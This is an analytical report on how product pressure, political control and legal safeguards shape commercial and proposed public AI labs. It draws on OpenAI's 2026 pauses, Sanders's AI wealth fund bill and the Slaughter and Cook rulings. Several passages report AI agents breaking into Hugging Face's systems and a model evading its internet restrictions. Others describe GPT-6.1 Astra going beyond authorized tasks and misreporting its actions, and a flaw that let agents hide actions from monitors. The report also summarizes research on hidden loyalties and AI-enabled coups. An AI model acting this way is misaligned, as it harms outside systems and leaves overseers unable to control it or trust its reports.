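Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change resulted from product pressure, because Anthropic needs to stay near the frontier to sell its models and also believes it needs to stay there to do useful safety research. Rivalry clearly mattered, and according to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive had voiced similar concerns about slowing down alone. Political pressure probably did not cause the change. Anthropic announced it on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, but Karnofsky had been arguing for it for about a year.

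A voluntary policy is also easy to revise. Anthropic issued four more versions by July 8, 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI tested that prediction within six months.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of cyberattack skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let work resume case by case. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in, might have reached "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework.

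On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security measures. Monitoring also took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

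The delay was fairly short. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the August 7 warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's most capable widely deployed model.

A second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to halt an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most urgent kind of alert. If this was that kind of alert, staff acted far too slowly. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and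 tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic, by contrast, insisted days before OpenAI's August announcement that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September its leaders urged AI companies in general to slow model development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. That request fits the company's argument that a careful developer should not pause alone.

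### The shelved release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released that month. The Free Press Journal reported that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorized and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Her team had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and a more persistent model is also more likely to carry on without permission.

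This case is the best evidence that a commercial lab can put safety ahead of a product. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, before any customer had used the model, and announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. The reforms after the sycophancy episode may have helped, since in April 2025 deception was not normally a reason to block a launch.

But the decision hurt OpenAI's business less than it might have, because the company was already selling a new flagship model. Customers also dislike an assistant that misreports its work, so the safer choice was also better for sales. In April 2025 safety and sales had conflicted, because users enjoyed the fault. Product pressure is probably most dangerous for safety when customers like a fault or when someone else bears the harm.

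### Outside pressure on the companies

OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure when it made these decisions. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development.

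OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. This could push a company to release products faster or to be more careful, because investors want new products but are wary of a company whose software breaks into other people's systems. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

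Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that the August measures were simply a reaction to the break-in. In its own post, however, OpenAI named the break-in as one of two developments behind them. The pauses show that a commercial lab will stop when the danger is public and another company has been harmed. They are weaker evidence of what it would do about a risk that only its own staff knew about.

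### Commercial labs on the five yardsticks

Product pressure distorts some parts of a commercial lab's work much more than others.

| Yardstick | Distortion by product pressure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab studies | Slight to moderate | Research on emotional reliance did not affect releases until 2025 |
| What it may publish | Moderate | Both companies report failures, but choose their own tests and redactions |
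| What the model says | Severe, but brief | GPT-4o's sycophancy |
| Who leads | Moderate to severe | OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 |
| Whether it can refuse or stop | Moderate | Anthropic's dropped pledge, against OpenAI's pauses and shelved release |

Evidence is scarcest on how product pressure affects research, because outsiders rarely learn which projects a company turned down. In August 2026, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved research to more secure systems, which suggests that products don't always come first.

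Since June 2026, the companies have published more bad news than the American testing center has, but outsiders do not always confirm their good news. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorized attacks through the software supply chain. The tests differ, so both results may be right. OpenAI did let two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. They published their discovery of a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, but they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

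The most telling case on leadership dates from November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, but they could not enforce their decision against the investors and employees the company needed. The dispute was not plainly about safety, so it is better evidence of who held power at OpenAI than of what they used it for.

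### Pressures a public lab would share

Public funding would not remove rivalry between labs. A publicly funded safety lab would still have to stay near the frontier for its findings to apply to the models people use, so its director could make almost the same argument against pausing unilaterally that Anthropic makes. Ministers would make it too, especially if the rival lab were Chinese.

Officials who pay for a lab also want visible results. George Heilmeier asked DARPA's researchers for milestones in the 1970s, and a minister defending billions in spending would want something to announce before the next election. A new model that beats a commercial one is easier to announce than a finding that a training method does not work. A lab that offered its model to the public to win support would collect the kind of user ratings that misled OpenAI.

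A lab without a profit motive could also have the bias that Karnofsky described. Suppose a law required a public lab to stop training whenever a model crossed a danger threshold. If the lab's researchers found that a model had crossed it, the lab's staff and computers would sit idle, and legislators might ask why they were paying for them. The researchers would therefore have much the same reason as Anthropic's to decide that the evidence was unclear. Having outsiders judge the evidence would help, provided their own budget did not depend on the answer.

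Safeguards would cost a public lab money as well. Suppose the lab in the earlier example spends half of its $600 million annual computing budget on running models. Monitoring all of this work at OpenAI's estimated rate would take about $60 million of computing a year. A company can hope to cover this from growing sales, but a public lab would have to cut its experiments or ask for a larger appropriation.

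A public lab would not need to sell anything, so it would have no subscribers to keep, no share sale to prepare for and no developer conference to fill with new products. It would not have to weigh safety filters against complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters block. It could also keep a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra unreleased for years to study why it misreported its own actions, while a company has good reason to fix the fault quickly and move on to a version it can sell.

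## Democratic accountability and political capture in public ownership proposals

Public funding would free a lab from having to sell products, but some supporters want it because they think the public should decide what happens to a technology that may change everyone's life. Between 2024 and 2026, politicians, scholars and AI companies proposed several ways to give the public a share of the companies or a lab of its own. The proposals differ in what the government would own and in what it could decide. A government can own a lot and have little control over decisions, or the reverse.

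### Sanders's 50% stake

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill would give the government half of every company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI. It covers chip makers and owners of large data centers as well as labs. In an article earlier that month, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders objected that a handful of billionaires were developing AI with "virtually no democratic input".

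The companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with one billion shares would issue another billion to the government, cutting a founder's 20% stake to 10%. The bill uses gross receipts only to decide which companies must pay. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, misreads it as a tax on gross receipts that would leave companies with less to reinvest. R Street's stronger objection is that the plan would let officials politicize the companies' decisions.

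A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, taking four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It is unclear whether that protection would survive the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the trade commissioners. The AI commission would not write rules, judge cases or sue, but it would have great power over some of the country's largest companies.

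The bill does not stagger the members' terms. If the first seven took office together, whoever was president five years later could replace the whole commission.

With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, and it could pass one with the support of a single small investor. It would also choose as many directors as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. The goals are broad enough to justify opposite decisions, so a director could cite public safety to refuse a military contract or to accept it.

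*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a 5% annual payout could give every American more than $1,000. That is about $350 billion a year. If the commission forced a pause that lowered the companies' value by 10%, the payout would eventually fall by about $35 billion, or roughly $100 a person. Voters would then have a financial reason to oppose a pause, so public ownership could shift commercial pressure onto elected officials without reducing it.

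Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 but will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

### Equity deals and OpenAI's wealth fund

Trump has talked about smaller stakes. In June 2026 he said government shares in AI companies could become "a partnership with the American public", according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. That autumn he told TIME he would not nationalize the leading labs but might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's Italian article *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

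The likely model for public ownership of AI companies is the government's stake in Intel, the American chip maker. The government invested $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company in 2025 and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such a stake gives officials little formal power, but their informal power is harder to judge. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) supports public ownership but criticizes the government's equity deals for giving the public little or no say. It reports that the Commerce Department demanded the Intel shares while it was winding up a grant from the previous administration.

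By late October 2026 the administration had announced 43 such deals, worth about $30 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that many have custom terms whose legal basis no court has tested, and that nobody manages the whole portfolio.

OpenAI has encouraged public stakes in AI companies, proposing a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman suggested the leading companies each give 5% of their equity. The main purpose is to share the money, and a 5% shareholder could not normally block anything alone. The payouts might also be modest. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has reportedly sought, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, and paying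 out a twentieth of that each year would give each American about $10 a year.

Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company by July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it would have a conflict of interest whenever it regulated either company, because restricting exports of Anthropic's models could raise the value of the government's OpenAI shares.

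### Government-run and allied labs

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, argues that the government should build its own AI rather than buy stakes in companies. The government would own data centers, train its own models and employ the staff directly. Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate private AI companies like utilities, for example by stopping a cloud provider from favoring its own AI lab over competing ones. Theirs is the closest of the proposals to a public safety lab, because they think that companies invest far too little in safety and that public researchers need their own frontier models to study it.

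Other plans would bring in American allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by about 2028, in a secure project linked to a coalition of democracies. He favoured this and expected the project to answer to the national security chain of command.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) considers Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, as a possible model. The American share was initially 61%, and important decisions also needed the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Under similar rules for an AI lab, a training run would need Washington's agreement and the support of some allies. These rules would protect the allies much less in a crisis if all the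 computers were in the United States, since the American government could seize them.

| Proposal | What the public would own | Who would exercise control | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | Seven commissioners | Block shareholder decisions and choose about half the board |
| Trump's possible stakes | Perhaps 5–10% of some companies | Whichever department made the deal | Little, formally |
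| OpenAI's wealth fund | Reportedly 5% of each leading company | A national fund | Mainly how to share the money |
| Vanderbilt's public AI | Data centers and models | Federal managers under political appointees | What the lab studies, builds and releases |
| US-led allied project | A joint lab | Member governments, probably with an American veto | The same, and which members may use the models |

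### Control without ownership

A government can take over a privately owned company's important decisions through contracts, export rules, security requirements or threats. Convergence Analysis, a research group, used "soft nationalization" in roughly this sense in 2024. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer instead uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing, and "hard" to mean outright ownership. The definition based on control is more useful for judging political risk. The Intel deal gave the government a large stake but few formal powers, whereas an export order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 although the government owned none of the company.

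Ordinary regulation restricts companies too, but a regulator normally applies a published rule to all of them, and a company can challenge the rule in court. Soft nationalization relies more on private demands, often backed by a threat. The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic in February 2026 are the clearest example.

Regulation can also give a government a great deal of control. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes a law that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on November 30, 2026. Above certain capability thresholds, an authority could stop a model's training or deployment if safeguards were missing, even without an immediate danger. Companies might also have to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to develop AI further. An agency with these powers would have more control over the pace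 of AI than a government with a tenth of the shares. It would act under a public law, but officials could still misuse the law to hold back a company they disliked.

### The argument for public control

Sanders and other supporters of public control rely on an argument with four premises, although they seldom set it out in full:

1. Decisions about the most powerful AI systems will affect everyone, and some of them will be impossible to reverse.
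2. Decisions of that size need the consent of the people they affect.
3. Nobody elected the owners and managers of private labs, and voters cannot remove them.
4. Voters can remove the politicians who control public bodies.

Public bodies, the argument concludes, should therefore make these decisions.

Even the companies' leaders largely accept that the decisions affect everyone. Portfolio reports that on the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said they would rather not build superintelligence than have humanity give up control over its future.

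The premise about consent is also plausible, but people consent to many large risks through general laws. Legislatures regulate medicines and nuclear power plants without owning the companies that make or run them. The argument therefore supports public authority over AI more directly than public ownership. The consent argument also applies to people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who will be affected by American AI but can't vote in American elections. An allied project would include a few more countries but still leave out most of the world.

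Voters cannot remove a company's managers. Customers, courts and investors can pressure them, but these groups have their own interests. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, employees and investors secured his return, and the public had no part in it.

The premise that voters can hold a public lab accountable by removing politicians is the weakest. Voters have one ballot to judge a government on taxes, war, health care and AI, and few of them may have heard of the official who runs the lab. An election also comes too late if a decision can't be reversed. Still, elections do change who is in charge. The November 2026 midterms gave Congress new committee chairs, who can demand documents from the government, while no public vote could replace the owners of a private lab.

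### Three critics

Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work and that government ownership would replace this process with political decisions about which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows a danger to free speech. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument about innovation is strong against Sanders's bill but weaker against a single public lab, which would leave companies free to compete. His objection to officials choosing technical approaches applies fully to the lab.

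David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, has warned that AI is more likely to be used by governments to monitor people and control what they read than to turn against its developers. He aimed this warning mainly at Democrats, but it applies equally to the administration he joined, which cited only its opponents' ideas as an example of dogma in its order on AI neutrality.

In February 2026, Dean Ball, a former official who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, described Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on Anthropic as an attempt to kill the company. Ball has no obvious hostility to Trump, so his criticism is good evidence that fear of government power over AI extends beyond one party.

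These objections are hard for Sanders to answer because presidents he opposes would also appoint the commissioners who vote the public's shares. His lists and party limits would reduce the risk, but presidents have evaded similar rules, as when Trump dismissed most of the board that protected Voice of America's director. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises Sanders's two goals, democratic control and shared wealth, but prefers another way to reach them.

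### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, raises a more serious objection to concentrated control. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders and civil servants must keep the ministries running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

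Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that many institutions then adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI capabilities in areas such as cyberattack, weapons design or strategic planning.

A government with the only frontier lab in the country would have exclusive access to that lab's models. A head of government who also chose the lab's director could press for models that put the leader's orders first. Such power threatens the main argument for public control, because elections can correct a government only while they remain fair. A government could use the models to watch its opponents, manipulate the vote or stay in office after losing.

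Davidson and colleagues recognize that company executives could try something similar, so their argument counts against a private monopoly as well as a public one. It depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, which today's systems cannot do. Altman and Brockman also defend competition as a check on concentrated power, although they run a competitor and benefit from that conclusion.

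Staff have acted as a check on political control of government-funded institutions. Manhattan Project scientists petitioned the president, and Voice of America journalists went to court over orders they thought unlawful. A lab whose AI systems did most of the work would employ fewer people who could object in these ways, and its managers could replace them more easily.

Davidson and colleagues recommend prohibiting AI systems from helping with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic could complicate the first recommendation. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, the same reasoning might let the Defense Department exclude a model that refuses to help with a coup.

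### What the public AI authors say about capture

Sitaraman and Pascal wrote before most of the events that make capture look likely. Their replies to critics cover cost, competition from China and whether the government can hire fast enough. But elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that the federal government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they recommend strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. They expect accountability to come from political appointees who manage risks for the president, from Congress and from the press.

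These channels have a mixed record. White House officials caused the trouble at the American testing center, and questions from Congress had not brought back the center's reports by early November 2026. The press did best, revealing what had happened.

A better reply is that Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI to exist alongside private AI. The government would have its own frontier models but not the only ones, which answers much of the argument about coups. Sitaraman and Pascal also point out that private owners can threaten democratic decisions, citing Elon Musk's control over the Starlink satellites that Ukraine has used in its war with Russia. A public lab would make the government less dependent on such owners. But private labs would check the government only if they could refuse its demands, and soft nationalization could take away that ability without changing who owns them.

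### Five tests

Officials who capture a public body seldom admit it, and may sincerely believe that they are serving the public. It is easier to examine how they used their power than why. Five questions help:

1. **General rules:** Did they apply a rule that existed before the dispute and covers everyone in the same position?
2. **Published reasons:** Did they give reasons that outsiders can check?
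3. **Reversibility:** Could the next government undo the decision at a reasonable cost?
4. **Court review:** Can the people it affects ask an independent judge to examine it?
5. **Equal treatment of opponents:** Does it affect the government's supporters and critics alike, and would the officials accept it if their opponents were in office?

Sanders's bill does well on general rules because it covers every company above a revenue threshold, while Trump's separately negotiated stakes do badly. The bill also requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, though not its reasons. It does less well on court review because it protects directors from lawsuits for pursuing the bill's broad goals.

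Budget decisions are always specific, so ending one program will fail a test that requires general rules, even when nobody has a bad motive. Officials can also pass that test with a rule that sounds general but affects only one lab. Reversibility and equal treatment deserve the most weight, because voters can correct many other mistakes as long as they can change the government and the opposition can compete fairly.

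### Three invented examples

Suppose a public lab spends $200 million a year on alignment research. A party campaigns on moving this money to medical AI, wins the election and, after an open debate, passes a law to do it. The lab keeps its models and data, and the researchers may publish their finished work. People who think misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe would call this a terrible decision, and they might be right. But it is democratic accountability, because the reasons are public and a later legislature can restore the money, although rebuilding the team would take years. The case would look very different if ministers used the same law to end the program two weeks after its researchers had found a dangerous fault in a model the government was using, and then kept the finding secret.

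A second lab discovers, 60 days before an election, that people can trick the government's benefits chatbot into revealing claimants' records. A rule several years old lets ministers delay publication of a security flaw for up to 90 days while engineers fix it. The minister uses all 90, so voters learn about the flaw a month after the election. He has followed a general rule and has a good security reason, but the delay also helps him. The best evidence of whether this is capture would be how he treated earlier flaws. It probably is if he usually allowed publication after three weeks, especially for systems that the previous government had bought, and probably isn't if he always used the full 90 days. A better rule would let him withhold only the method, as GAO did after its chatbot tests.

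In the last example, a legislature responds to a terrorist attack by giving the interior ministry sole use of the public lab's strongest model for a year. The measure passes by four to one, and polls show public approval. The ministry may renew the arrangement itself, and judges can review it only in secret hearings. Despite its strong democratic support, this decision does worst on the most important tests. The opposition, the courts and the press would have no comparable model with which to check the ministry's claims, and the officials who benefit from the arrangement would decide when it ends. The legislature could fix much of this by giving access to evaluators outside the executive branch and requiring a new vote for each extension. If the emergency continued, a majority that large should be able to pass an extension easily.

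## Legal and financial protections against political control

A legislature can make it harder for future governments to interfere with a public lab by protecting its director, locking in its funding, or placing a contractor, university, treaty or outside evaluator between the lab and ministers. Each measure weakens some of the five levers of control (money, appointments, conditions on outputs, secrecy and assigned missions), but officials keep the others.

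### Removal protection after *Slaughter* and *Cook*

Removal protection prevents a president who dislikes an official's findings from replacing that official before the term ends, unless the president proves misconduct. American agencies relied on this protection for 91 years after the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) that Franklin Roosevelt could not fire a federal trade commissioner without cause.

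In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officers who use it are accountable to voters only if the president can fire them. But he kept one part of the earlier decision, under which an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be subject to the president's removal power.

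Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, though he did not fully define the term. He also noted that Congress has chartered bodies with no such power, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. A lab that trains models and publishes papers looks much more like Georgetown than like the Federal Trade Commission.

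The case of the US Institute of Peace is a reason not to rely on that resemblance. Congress created the institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit that studies and helps to settle conflicts abroad, and it doesn't regulate anyone. Donald Trump fired its appointed directors in 2025, and a trial judge found that he had no power to do so because the institute fell outside the core of the executive branch, according to The Washington Times (2025). That June the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended her ruling, holding that the institute "exercises substantial executive power", mainly because of its role in foreign policy, and that its nonprofit form made no difference. The order was preliminary and came a year before *Slaughter*, so another court might now decide differently.

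A safety lab could end up in the same position if it negotiated testing standards with foreign governments or advised on export controls. The risk would be greater if a law banned the release of any model that failed the lab's tests, because the lab would then be acting against private companies. The more the government relies on a lab's judgments, the weaker the legal case for protecting the person who makes them. The dissenting justices thought the ruling exposed even the Chemical Safety Board, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The board investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone.

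On the same day, five justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, they refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, while she contested his allegation of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the five justices saw the Fed as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had shielded from politics. The service infers that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection, but there is no obvious one for an AI lab.

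*Cook* may help a lab more through its procedural rules. The justices held that the president must give a Federal Reserve governor notice and a chance to respond, and that judges may keep her in office while the case continues. Quick relief matters because the director of Voice of America won his case only after officials had closed most of the broadcaster. But the ruling helps only officials whom Congress may lawfully protect from removal.

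Congress can also slow a president down without protecting officials from removal. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation among the rules that remain available. However, if a seven-member board must approve the lab's spending, a president could stop the lab's work by firing four members and leaving the board without a quorum. Congress can avoid this by requiring the board's vote only to dismiss the director, cancel a line of research or hold back a report.

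Legal protection against removal does not stop a president from pressuring an official to leave. In May 2025 Trump announced that he had fired Kim Sajet, director of the National Portrait Gallery. The gallery is part of the Smithsonian Institution, whose board includes the chief justice and members of Congress. The board replied that personnel decisions belonged to the Smithsonian's head, but Sajet resigned within two weeks of Trump's announcement. Ordinary researchers may also be vulnerable to removal, because *Slaughter* did not settle whether its reasoning extends to civil servants, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

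### Advance and formula funding

Funding that a legislature commits years ahead protects a lab from a single bad budget, but its record is mixed. Congress cancelled the advance funding of American public broadcasters, Germany's constitutional court had to enforce the broadcasting fee commission's figures, and the British testing institute's multi-year settlement is a plan that ministers can rewrite.

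A funding formula gives stronger protection, because a standing law provides the money without an annual vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises American lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve up to a legal cap. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve. That July, Congress cut the cap from 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating costs to 6.5%, before adjusting for inflation.

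The formula kept the bureau out of annual budget fights, but it did not shield it from a president who could choose the person entitled to request the money. A lab's funding formula would have to pay out automatically, and the law would have to protect the person who receives the money.

### Irrevocable endowments

A funder that hands over the whole sum at the start can no longer threaten to withhold it. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an irrevocable endowment for a small AI governance institute, which would separate its research from its funders. The institute would have about 14 resident scholars, cost about $12 million a year, and be located well away from any political capital.

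The size of the endowment depends on how much the institute can safely spend each year. At 4%, a budget of $12 million needs

$12 million ÷ 0.04 = $300 million.

A lab that spends $1 billion a year would need an endowment of $25 billion. The proposed European lab, at €10–12 billion a year, would need €250–300 billion, several times the endowment of Harvard, the richest university in the world.

These sums assume that costs stay level. If costs keep rising quickly, an endowment can still pay for a permanent research staff, but it can't keep a lab at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If a lab's annual spending started at $1 billion and had to grow at that rate, the lab would spend about $23 billion in its first four years and use up its $25 billion endowment in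 the fifth.

Governments also find it hard to give up control of money they have granted. The Biden administration placed $20 billion for clean energy projects in accounts at Citibank for eight nonprofits. In early 2025 the Trump administration got the bank to freeze the accounts and then cancelled the grants. The money was in a private bank, but the nonprofits held it under grant agreements that officials claimed the right to end. To create an endowment, the government would need to transfer ownership of the money outright.

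The Oversight Board reviews decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram. According to Wallsten, their owner, Meta, put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board. The trust secures the board's income but gives it no power over Meta. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking program, the board could only criticize the announcement afterwards as hasty.

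Wallsten adds that political influence over an institution is strongest at its creation, when founders choose its board and write its mandate. A government that endowed a lab could therefore fix its own preferences in place for decades, and the next government could not use a budget vote to correct them.

### Contractor-run research centers

The United States already does much of its public research through outside organizations. In a federally funded research and development center, an agency sets the purpose and pays, while a university, nonprofit or company runs the lab under a long-term contract and employs the staff. The contractor can pay more than the civil service does, and the president cannot fire its employees, which weakens political control through appointments.

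The Federation of American Scientists wants its National AI Laboratory to take this form, with the Commerce Department as sponsor. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full version would be comparable to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has a budget of about $130 million. Both versions would mostly test models that others had built, and perhaps train small ones for experiments, but would not train frontier models. The federation expects the freedom to publish to attract researchers frustrated by company secrecy.

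The plan leaves other means of political control largely in place. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Recent centers took about 18 months to open, long enough for an election to change who oversees them. The federation would give the existing testing center a role in overseeing the new lab, so an official who controlled the testing center would have a way to influence the lab. The federation also acknowledges past complaints that the Energy Department micromanaged its contractors after tightening supervision.

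Sponsors can also change the contractor or cut the budget. The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943, but after a series of security lapses the Energy Department opened the contract to competition, and a consortium of the university and several companies took over in 2006. In February 2024 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the federation holds up as a success, laid off about 530 people, or 8% of its staff. NASA had told it to cut spending on a Mars mission while Congress was still deciding that year's budget. A hostile administration could take the same steps for political reasons, although these two cases don't look like political capture, since the security lapses were real and the Mars mission was badly over budget.

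### A university model: Apertus

In Switzerland, universities rather than a ministry built a publicly funded language model. The two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, released Apertus in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre, which ETH Zurich runs. The Swiss parliament sets a four-year spending ceiling for the institutes and approves the money each year. The ETH Board, which supervises them, has backed their joint AI program for 2025 to 2028, and the telecom company Swisscom is a partner.

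The Swiss government appoints the board and the presidents of both institutes, so it could use appointments to exert influence. But the constitution guarantees academic freedom, and the institutes' researchers decided how to train the model. This arrangement makes it harder for the government to impose conditions on outputs or assign missions, though it depends on the government respecting it.

Openness gives Apertus a further protection that doesn't depend on law. The developers published the model's weights, training recipe, data-preparation code and intermediate versions from the training run. If a later government pressed them to slant a new version, outsiders could compare it with the old one. Officials could not recall copies people had already downloaded. A lab that built dangerous models to study them could not use this protection, because publishing the weights would make those models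 available to anyone.

Apertus is also far from the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus. By that estimate, Grok 4 took roughly 80 times as much computing as Apertus. Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024. That is good enough for much research on how language models work, but not for finding out what the most capable ones can do.

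Universities do not always withstand political pressure. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands about hiring and admissions. Harvard sued and won in district court that September. Columbia, which lost about $400 million in grants, agreed in July to pay $221 million to settle. Harvard's endowment was more than three times as large as Columbia's, which probably made refusal easier, though the two universities differed in other ways.

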